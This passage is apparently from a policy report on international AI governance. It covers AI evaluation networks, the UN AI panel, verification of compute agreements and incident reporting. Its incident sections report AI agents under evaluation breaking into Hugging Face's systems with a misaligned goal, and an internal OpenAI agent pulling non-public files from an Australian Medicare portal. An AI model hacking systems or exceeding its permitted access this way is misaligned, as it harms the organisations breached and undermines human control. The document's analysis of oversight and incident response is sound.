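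The network's announcements include no budget, and its members appear to hold the money. Britain promised its own institute £100 million over two years when it set it up in 2023. Wilkinson and colleagues call this a significant investment but say the major private labs spend more in a week.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It presents testing mainly as a way to build public trust so that people adopt AI, and uses the word "safety" only in the old name. The UK, which had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute,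 became the network's coordinator.

The network kept the same members, who had been comparing test methods from the start, so less changed in practice than the new name suggests. But a network for measurement has less reason to discuss what governments should do when a model turns out to be dangerous. The narrower purpose may also have made it easier for the United States to stay, since the Trump administration opposes most AI regulation. The announcement does not give this as a reason.

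In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on, in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* from AISI, the British institute. They said evaluators should state what a test is for, describe it well enough for others to repeat, report how uncertain the result is, and consider whether a model behaves differently in other languages. The members had not settled how much to publish about tests of dangerous abilities, or how to test a whole AI system, meaning a model plus the software and tools around it.

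The network finished its first guidance document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in mid-2026, about twenty months after its founding. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document advises independent evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full capabilities. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each published an article on one of the unsettled questions. The members plan to work next on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

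This resembles the work of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent years improving methods for detecting nuclear tests when there was no treaty to apply them to. But the Group brought together scientists from rival countries, while the network leaves out the country whose compliance the United States would most want to check.

### The UN panel and the American objection

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), they write annual reports on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and shorter briefs on new issues. The reports cover only non-military AI and are meant to inform governments without prescribing policy.

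In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted on the 40 nominees to its artificial intelligence panel because the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian nominee who, it said, managed a leading state-owned bank.

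The American delegate said the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a related series of government meetings, were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try to regulate technologies that she believed would decide economic and strategic competition. Secretary-General António Guterres argued that the panel would let all countries take part in AI discussions on an equal footing, whatever their technical capacity (Euronews (2026)).

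The American objection applies poorly to the panel, which cannot regulate anything, but it is much more serious for a future inspectorate. Many of the largest AI companies are American, so an inspectorate that the United States rejected would be shut out of much of the industry. Wilkinson and colleagues add that Washington has little incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. They also think China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its training processes or to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

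The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first full report for 2027 (UN Scientific Panel on AI (2026)). The panel's first brief, published on 21 September, covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed them to do so. It warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

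The brief shows that the panel can respond quickly to an event. But the panel's mandate is to assemble and assess existing research, and it has no right to question a company's staff or examine its computers. It therefore could not assess an incident that a company kept secret.

### Doubts about the panel's independence

The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain fund the UN Scientific Panel on AI, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the preliminary report names these donors without giving amounts or conditions. The report also contains no declarations of the members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations.

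Tucker and colleagues also criticise the report for relying heavily on AI developers' evidence while warning that developers assess their own systems, and for presenting a broad consensus among forty experts without showing where they disagreed. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this proves outside influence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism comes from people who want the panel to work. They propose a standing committee on conflicts of interest and a common fund to replace earmarked national donations. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, agrees that the claims of independence need more support. He also argues that the UN has long treated the spread of AI as inevitable and necessary, and he finds the same assumption in the panel's work.

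Some of these problems go back to the negotiations. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes them in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would get its rules of procedure. Nearly everyone wanted to keep the technology industry at a distance, but four of the panel's forty experts work mainly for big American technology companies.

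In September, the UN announced that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". This assurance is useful because governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. But the UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. Oweke says governments had not wanted to give that office the job.

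The announcement also left open the questions about donors and members' interests. Four days later the news site Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" (Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*).

Better disclosure of such ties would probably repair most of the damage for a panel that writes reports. A verification body would face closer scrutiny, because a government accused of cheating has a strong reason to look for them. Iraq kept all inspectors out from the end of 1998 until 2002, citing allegations that some UN inspectors had spied.

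### What a verifier would have to check

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the most detailed study of the technical side. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, and that treaties may have to cover secret military uses. They then judged which agreements governments could verify immediately and which after five years of serious work.

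| Type of agreement | Example | Verifiable today | After five years of serious work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of knowledge | Sharing what is known about AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Same |
| Transfer of resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pooled resources | A joint international project | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency preparation | Detecting and responding to dangerous computations | No | Maybe |
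| Regulation of data centres | Rules on training and running models | No | Yes |
| Regulation of weapons | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most proposals for controlling dangerous AI involve rules for data centres, but it is difficult for a country to prove what its computers did without revealing military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a way to do this. As a data centre runs, its hardware produces short codes, called cryptographic commitments, that are tied to the exact code and data in use but do not reveal them. The country later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. The neutral centre uses the codes to check that the country has submitted the true data. It then runs tests that both sides have reviewed and releases only the results.

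The codes could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new equipment attached to a data centre's network. In both cases, inspectors would first have to examine the hardware and then monitor it continuously. Otherwise a country could tamper with the hardware that produces the evidence.

Simpler checks could start sooner. MIRI, the group whose draft treaty would halt superintelligent AI, says in a *Summary* of its earlier study that inspectors could visit data centres almost at once to count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. This does not really contradict the Oxford table, because counting chips shows how much computing power a country has, but not whether it is using the chips to train a forbidden model. To find that out, inspectors would need logs of the chips' activity and would have to re-run a sample of the work on computers that both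 sides trusted. MIRI also suggests monitoring electricity use and network traffic from outside, but thinks a determined cheat could probably evade these methods.

The two groups give these lead times:

| Task | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and examining chips in person | Almost immediate, once inspectors have access | MIRI |
| Checks based on interviews and other access to staff | Comparatively quick | Harack and colleagues |
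| New monitoring equipment outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| Rules on data-centre computations, checked at scale | A few years of intense work | Harack and colleagues |
| New monitoring features inside the chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |

The estimate of several months deserves the most caution. Harack and colleagues present it as a possibility and say that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of installing network equipment at scale. New chip features take longer because somebody has to design them, persuade rival governments that they contain nothing hidden, and wait until the new chips make up a meaningful share of those in use. All the estimates depend on governments deciding to do the work, so the time since July 2025 has not by itself brought any of these tools closer.

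Building the institution could take longer than building the equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for an international AI agency but accepts that such institutions may take years or decades to create. The IAEA's rules took ten years, so it makes sense to start on the rules and equipment for AI verification at the same time.

### The agency that MIRI proposes

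MIRI wants a new body because it is proposing a specific agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of the Executive Council governing the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks.

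The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit is low enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took roughly four times the permitted computation to train. To enforce the limits, governments would have to locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how people use them. The draft would also restrict some AI research and use interviews and whistleblowers to help expose violations.

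Neither existing body could easily grow into this agency. The network has no Chinese member, and the UN panel has no enforcement role. A council of two rivals would also work very differently from both. It could act quickly when the two governments agreed, but the armistice commissions in Korea and Indochina show that inspections can stall when they depend on agreement between rivals.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They still want its text ready, because they think a deal will become harder to verify as chips spread and training methods improve. They also set out a staged version that starts from present conditions, in which existing institutions could help at first.

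### Who would do the inspecting

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, researchers connected with the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, wrote *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* after a workshop in April 2026. The paper compares AI with earlier arms control, using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an institution supplied the inspectors 47% of the time.

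They conclude that a large AI treaty needs a purpose-built inspectorate, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be too hard to coordinate and governments would find a neutral body's findings harder to dismiss. Their figures support this conclusion less strongly than they suggest. Even among the larger treaties, institutions supplied the inspectors only 47% of the time, and that figure appears to include treaties that gave the work to an existing organisation, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the IAEA. The data are therefore better evidence for using an institution than for founding a new one.

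The points about AI itself are stronger. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer private employers competing for them. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years, so it already loses experienced people, and such a rule would hurt an AI inspectorate more.

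But many of the tasks, such as counting chips or checking the seals on a cabinet, do not require knowing how to train a leading model, so they would not need people at the top of that pay range. The shortage would be worst for people who judge what a model can do or look for ways around the monitoring. National institutes could lend some of these people, as governments lent specialists to the first UN inspectorate in Iraq, though that arrangement made it easier to accuse the specialists of working for their own governments.

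Inspection rules for AI would also become outdated quickly. The chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have not fundamentally changed, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The network took about two years to produce one nonbinding guidance document. Governments could not renegotiate a treaty every year, so they would have to let a technical body revise the procedures without requiring every member to ratify each change.

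The same problem affects anything that governments put in reserve. A dormant AI body's legal powers might still work after ten years, but its tests and manuals would be useless unless somebody had kept revising them. This makes an AI body an even worse candidate for complete dormancy than the nuclear and chemical bodies.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want their inspectorate to rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, with on-site visits when the data looked suspicious. Certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have tended not to request one when the suspect had a powerful ally. No government would then have to make an accusation, but the suspect's government would still have to let the inspectors in.

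### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that major AI governance may become possible only after a disaster, so governments should prepare for the short period in which they might agree to it. They studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that governments responded best when institutions and experts were already in place and everyone accepted the basic facts.

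They most favour "off-the-shelf" agreements, which diplomats draft in advance and adapt when needed. Their example is a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are refrigerant gases. It existed in draft for years before governments adopted it in 2016 as the Kigali Amendment to the treaty on the ozone layer. A draft costs little to keep and has no staff to lose, but governments cannot enforce an agreement on data-centre inspections a month after signing it if the monitoring equipment does not exist.

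The paper also recommends building on the network of AI institutes, which it describes as the most likely host for international teams that could respond to an AI emergency. Governments would have to give the institutes a formal crisis role and fund it. The paper suggests starting with allies that already share intelligence. This is realistic about which countries would trust each other, but the resulting team would be suited to helping allies after an accident, not to checking on China.

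The COVID-19 pandemic is the best argument against relying on an existing body. The World Health Organization had existed for decades, but Wilkinson and colleagues describe it as weakened and without enforcement powers, and it could not coordinate the response effectively. Governments also disagreed about where the disease had come from and competed for vaccines. Having an institution already in place helped less than its supporters might have hoped, because it was weak and the facts were disputed.

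The Hugging Face incident was an early, limited test of this argument. In September 2026, the month of the UN panel's brief, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, which they arranged directly with each other rather than through either of the two existing bodies. But the incident was far smaller than the disasters Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind, and a warning channel requires much less than inspections do. The arrangement suggests only that the two governments may prefer to deal with each other directly when they are worried.

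The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* in August 2026. The report is about AI systems that increasingly do AI research themselves. Under the heading of option value, it recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint risk guidelines and prepare verification measures. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity for verification.

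The case for keeping the network is stronger if its members begin developing inspection methods, because it cannot verify anything at present and would otherwise have little to offer when a treaty came. Talks between the United States and China could deal with China's absence from the network. However, China might refuse to trust tools that allies developed. For this reason, Harack and colleagues would have the parties examine the equipment together, or even make it together.

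### Which assets would carry over

The network's test methods would be the most reusable part of its work. AI inspectors may have to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous, rather than check for a banned substance as chemical inspectors can, and governments would need a common way to measure that danger. If institutes in Singapore, Canada and France already tested models in comparable ways, negotiators would not have to invent a method.

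However, the network designed these methods for cooperative testing. A government that wanted to cheat could submit a weaker model than the one it used, so a verifier would also need proof that the submitted model was the one in use. The network also favours openness, whereas Harack and colleagues advise states to keep parts of their tests secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. The Canadian institute has begun to consider what evaluators should withhold, which would be useful preparation for verification.

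Some of the institutes' staff and contacts would carry over to verification work. The UN assembled its Syria team quickly in 2013 because other organisations had agreed in advance to lend people, and the AI institutes could make similar agreements cheaply. They would also need specialists in chips, data centres and hardware security, which the network's published guidance does not cover. The IAEA's first inspectors practised on reactors that friendly governments had volunteered, and the AI institutes could practise on a data centre if a member country offered one.

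The institutes' access to companies would not carry over to international verification. Companies allow it for testing and could withdraw it, and agreements with allied institutes would not give an inspector access to a Chinese data centre.

The UN panel has less to offer an inspectorate. Its members assess evidence and have no inspection teams to pass on, and it is not allowed to study military AI, where governments would most suspect one another of cheating. Its freedom from government direction makes it credible as a scientific body but would be awkward in a verification agency, which has to follow rules that governments have negotiated.

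Governments need a shared account of the danger before they will accept inspections, and the panel could still help provide one because it includes experts from countries that have no large AI institute of their own. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that it could also review what went wrong after a crisis. Its reviews would be more convincing if it first published its members' interests and its donors' payments.

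The members' terms end in February 2029, when the Assembly will have to appoint a new group. The United States cannot veto that decision the way Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's North Korea experts. A majority could therefore keep the panel going without American support, but could not use it to get inspectors into an American data centre.

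## International reporting of AI incidents

A body that collects incident reports can work without a right of entry, but only if someone who knows about an accident reports it or an outsider discovers it. As of late 2026, governments have two international arrangements for reporting AI incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of incidents that appear in the news. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents but have published almost nothing about how they will do it.

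### What the OECD collects

The OECD launched its AI Incidents Monitor in 2023. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes it as a tool that crawls the web for media reports of AI incidents and classifies them. This avoids the usual difficulty with incident reporting, which is getting a company or government to admit that an incident happened.

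However, the monitor contains only incidents that journalists discovered and thought worth a story. OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* opens with a woman who paid €830,000 to fraudsters using AI-generated images to pose as Brad Pitt. It also reports that France alone recorded more than 130,000 online scams in 2023. Most presumably never made the news, and the figure does not show how many involved AI. The monitor is also likely to miss accidents inside an AI company unless the company announces them or somebody leaks them.

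The OECD's definition of an AI incident, adopted in May 2024, covers any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. This is broad enough to include a biased hiring tool and a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" instead for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, and they found no consensus on the definition as of July 2025. Anyone comparing totals from two databases therefore has to check whether both include near misses.

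In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its staff found 88 criteria for describing an AI system or an incident in four existing sources, including the OECD's own AI incident monitor and its portal on product recalls. They cut these to 29 and grouped them under eight dimensions, such as the economic setting, the effects on people and the environment, and the system's tasks, inputs and outputs. Seven of the criteria are mandatory, including a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity, and how the AI system was connected to it.

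"Mandatory" here means only that a report is incomplete without these details. The OECD's article doesn't describe any duty on governments or companies to send reports. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, and both have companies report to national authorities. China's 2023 rules require companies to report "illegal content", which is different from an accident. Members' dues and voluntary grants usually fund OECD work, but the article doesn't give a budget or funder for the monitor.

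The OECD plans to let outsiders submit incidents directly. This should bring in cases that the press ignores, but probably not information held by companies. Three independent databases already accept public submissions, but Wei and Heim find that they often lack the information engineers would need to prevent a repeat. Most of the top contributors to the best-known one, the AI Incident Database, come from civil society, and such contributors can describe the harm but rarely have the logs needed to explain it.

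### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on the AI incident channel during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers it in one sentence: the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly identical wording but refers to "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI".

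Both governments also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China said the next exchange would take place "in November 2026", while the White House said "by November 2026". Neither text gives a start date for the incident channel.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries were establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. His wording suggests that the channel was still being set up.

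Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Both positions are compatible with a bilateral warning channel, because it would not regulate anyone. But when they met, the two countries were in a new dispute over American limits on chip exports. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI.

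### What they have left undefined

Neither government has published a threshold for sending a warning. In talks before the summit, Bessent mentioned uncontrollable agents, cyberattacks, and non-state groups that might use advanced AI, according to NTN24's *Estados Unidos y China abren un canal para incidentes de IA*. Two analysts gave their views to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

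The contact points are also undefined. Triolo thinks each side would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in an existing AI safety institute. The natural American host is the Commerce Department's testing centre, but its annual budget is only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. China has no single equivalent because several agencies and ministries share oversight of AI companies. An American official with an urgent warning would need to know which of them to call and whether it could give orders to the others.

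Protecting the information may be the hardest part. A useful warning might describe an unfixed weakness in a computer system or reveal what an unreleased model can do, and the recipient could exploit either. Trump has made clear that he does not want to share America's technological lead with China, and China presumably does not want to share its own secrets. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

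Lee and Hedlin raise the more basic problem that the governments themselves may not know about the incidents. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September does not require them to notify regulators either. A government task force is developing ways to report AI incidents, but it is not a regulator and cannot enforce these methods. China's government has more power over its companies, but somebody would still have to combine what its different agencies know before Beijing could send a reliable warning.

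### A military hotline that went unanswered

The United States and China already have a telephone link between their defence ministries, but its record is poor. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a report from the South China Morning Post, China suspended the hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, visited Taiwan. After American forces shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon on 4 February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. The two countries agreed to restore the link in November 2023 but have made little use of it since.

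The link already had equipment and known contacts at both ends, so settling those details for the AI channel would not guarantee an answer. China withheld conversation when it was angry. It could do the same with AI, and a serious incident would give it a reason to be angry.

The comparison is imperfect because Austin wanted a discussion, whereas a warning about a runaway agent can help the recipient even if it never replies. The governments could make it less likely that a warning is refused by agreeing that technical staff will accept written warnings even when relations are bad. That would not help if the country where the accident began decided to hide it. Other countries might not find out, because an AI agent's activity may be visible only in one company's logs, whereas the balloon was visible from the ground.

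Keeping the link did have some value, because the governments could restore it in 2023 without creating a new one. They are still trying to improve it. A military working group on crisis communication first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, but the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

### The Australian health portal

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved public and non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public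 health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, apparently did not notice.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Step | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reaches the non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
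| 14 September | They begin checking the claim | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, inform Australia's cyber intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident | 97 |

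Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* and some other accounts count one day more because it was still 18 June in California when the agent got in.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and ministers called the impact relatively minor, but the first public account was incomplete. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister described the agent's contacts with three other government sites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, as "entirely normal". The timeline published in November includes the agent's failed attempt to get non-public data from the Institute. A database entry based on the September coverage would have omitted this attempt.

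### What a reporting body would have changed

The prime minister's office found out about the incident after 92 days, and up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented it. The company found the incident only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, which it began doing after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. No reporting body could have shortened this first delay, because nobody yet had anything to report. Better monitoring at OpenAI or on the portal might have shortened it.

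OpenAI then took at least 29 days to send the email, and a working international body could have made the most difference at this stage. If the law had required notice within three days, Services Australia would have heard by mid-August and could have closed the portal about a month earlier. The agent's visit was long over, but an earlier closure would still have mattered because the weakness stayed open for 88 days and someone else might have found it. The deadline would have had to come from Australian or American law, or from a treaty that bound companies through one of them. Without such a rule, an international body could only have asked OpenAI to report sooner.

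The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, acknowledged that the handling could be better and that the inbox attracts hoaxes. An international body could have kept a list of verified contacts, so that a real warning from an AI company reached someone who would recognise it. This would have saved a day or two, though the agency would still have needed time to confirm the weakness.

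The list would also have helped the news reach the right people. Australia's AI Safety Institute belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, but it heard only after an adviser in Gallagher's office asked whether anyone had told it. Even then, part of the adviser's concern was that journalists would ask when the institute had been informed.

A working body might have warned other governments to check their own systems. OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models on 16 September, but the Australian case was not among them. Under OpenAI's new rules, cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track". Services Australia's security chief also wanted to limit publication. On 18 September he told the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement that neither side would release anything without the other's consent. There are good reasons to keep quiet about a weakness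 until someone has fixed it, so early warnings between governments would need to be confidential.

A body that only receives reports could not have confirmed OpenAI's account of what the agent took, because it would have had neither the logs nor a right to demand them. Services Australia had to check the company's notice against its own logs, and the government opened a forensic investigation.

The case also illustrates the US–China agreement's lack of a threshold for warnings. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, a warning would have been due under Triolo's suggested trigger but not under Chan's. But no US federal law required OpenAI to report the breach, so the US government might not have known about it.

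### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicine and dams, and identified seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. These dimensions make it easier to see what the OECD monitor and the US–China channel have decided.

| Dimension | OECD monitor | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|
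| Goal: learning or accountability | Learning | Quick warning and fewer misunderstandings |
| Who reports, and to whom | The news media, in effect, to the OECD | Each government to the other |
| Type: safety, rights or security | Broad, from scams to biased software | "Serious" incidents, otherwise undefined |
| Stage: hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Mainly harm | Undefined |
| Voluntary or mandatory | No duty to report | A political promise |
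| Whether the reporter is named | Rarely an issue, because the stories are public | Undefined |
| What happens after a report | The OECD classifies and analyses it | Undefined |

Wei and Heim say that few systems manage to pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually need opposite designs. People report their own mistakes more readily when they will not face a fine. The Australian government sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, as it was entitled to do, but a company that expects this reaction has less reason to voluntarily report its next accident. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency also has separate incident-reporting systems, but it divides them by type of site, with one each for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

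### When thin data are worth keeping

The OECD monitor is weak rather than dormant, because it collects cases all the time but has no access to the companies that know most about them. Its definitions and reporting form could be useful even if its collection of cases stayed poor. Governments that wanted a reporting treaty would have to agree on what counts as an incident, how to grade its severity and what every report must contain. The OECD has already cut 88 possible criteria to 29 with advice from policymakers and AI experts. China is not an OECD member and might object to the source, but negotiators can copy the form without joining the OECD, though somebody would still have to keep it up to date.

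The time series is harder to replace. If the OECD stopped collecting for five years and then resumed, it could recover only some of the missed stories, because web pages disappear and companies correct their accounts. A continuous record would let later researchers check when a kind of failure first appeared in public, or whether one they thought was new had happened before. A single well-documented case can be enough for this, so the database can be useful even if it is incomplete. Its rules do need to be consistent, because if the OECD changes its definition or its news sources without recording the date, a later reader could mistake the effect for a trend in incidents.

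Thin data become misleading when people treat the number of entries as the number of incidents. The total in a database built from news reports can rise because AI is causing more harm or because more journalists are covering it. It can also fall when editors tire of a familiar type of accident. In aviation, researchers can estimate the share of incidents that get reported because they have several sources to compare. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife were reaching the US regulator's reporting systems. A similar estimate for AI would require a second source that does not depend on the news, such as mandatory reports from companies.

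Comparing companies by their counts of public incidents is even riskier. OpenAI searched billions of runs and published six reports in one day. A competitor that never searched would have nothing to publish and would look safer. If governments used these counts to decide which companies to regulate, companies would learn not to search for incidents.

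## What the cases share, where they differ, and when keeping a body pays

Governments deciding what to do with an idle AI body can look at eleven earlier monitoring and investigating bodies that had to wait for work, lacked the power to do it, or closed. A dash in the table marks a missing cost figure.

| Body | Years idle or weak | Yearly cost | What governments kept | Who could set it to work | Later use | What it delivered |
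|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean armistice commission | Weak from 1953; no port inspections since 1956 | About $4m (around 2010) | Small delegations, a camp | Either army, if the four members agreed; now the UN Command | Yes, in the South only | A message channel; checks on military exercises |
| Vietnam control commission | Weak, 1954–1973 | — | Inspection teams, diplomats | India, Canada and Poland together | No; a new body took over | Oversight of the French withdrawal |
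| Laos control commission | Dormant, 1958–1961 | — | Mandate, agreed members | Britain and the Soviet Union, through India | Yes, in 1961 | Confirmation of a ceasefire |
| IAEA safeguards | No inspections, 1957–1962 | $354,000 (1965) | Statute, a few staff, draft rules | The agency's Board, with the inspected state's agreement | Yes, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | An inspectorate for the treaty |
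| Group of Scientific Experts | No treaty to serve, 1976–1996 | — | Scientists, methods, trials | Governments that volunteered stations | Yes, in 1996 | The layout of the test-ban seismic network |
| Test-ban organisation | No treaty in force since 1996 | About $139m (2025) | 293 stations, 140 stand-in inspectors | For inspections, nobody yet | Monitoring yes, inspections no | Detection of six North Korean tests |
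| UN chemical and biological roster | Idle, 1992–2013 | — | Legal trigger, guidelines, lists of experts | The Secretary-General, at any member's request | Yes, in 2013 | Findings of chemical attacks in Syria |
| Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission | Idle, 1992–2017 | — | 15 members, Swiss secretariat | Governments, usually with the other side's consent | Two cases | One public summary, one secret report |
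| Moscow Mechanism | Nine uses in its first thirty years | Little between missions | A rule, a list of experts | Ten states in urgent cases | Nine uses since March 2022 | Quick reports on human rights |
| UN inspectors for Iraq (UNMOVIC) | Waiting, 2000–2002; idle, 2003–2007 | About $12m | Staff, roster, archives | The Security Council, once Iraq gave way | In 2002, but not after 2003 | 731 inspections |
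| UN panel on North Korea | Weak, 2017–2024 | — | Nothing; eleven governments started a new team | The Security Council, by yearly renewal | No | 20 reports |

### Triggers, other work, practice and consent

An easy trigger does little to create demand for a body, but it shortens the delay once a government wants facts. The bodies with the easiest triggers were not used much more than the others during their quiet years. Any UN member could have asked the Secretary-General for an investigation, but none did for two decades, and ten states could have invoked the Moscow Mechanism over several wars but did not. When a government did ask for an investigation in Syria, the Secretary-General set up a mission within a day, whereas the Laos commission waited four months for outside powers to agree on using it.

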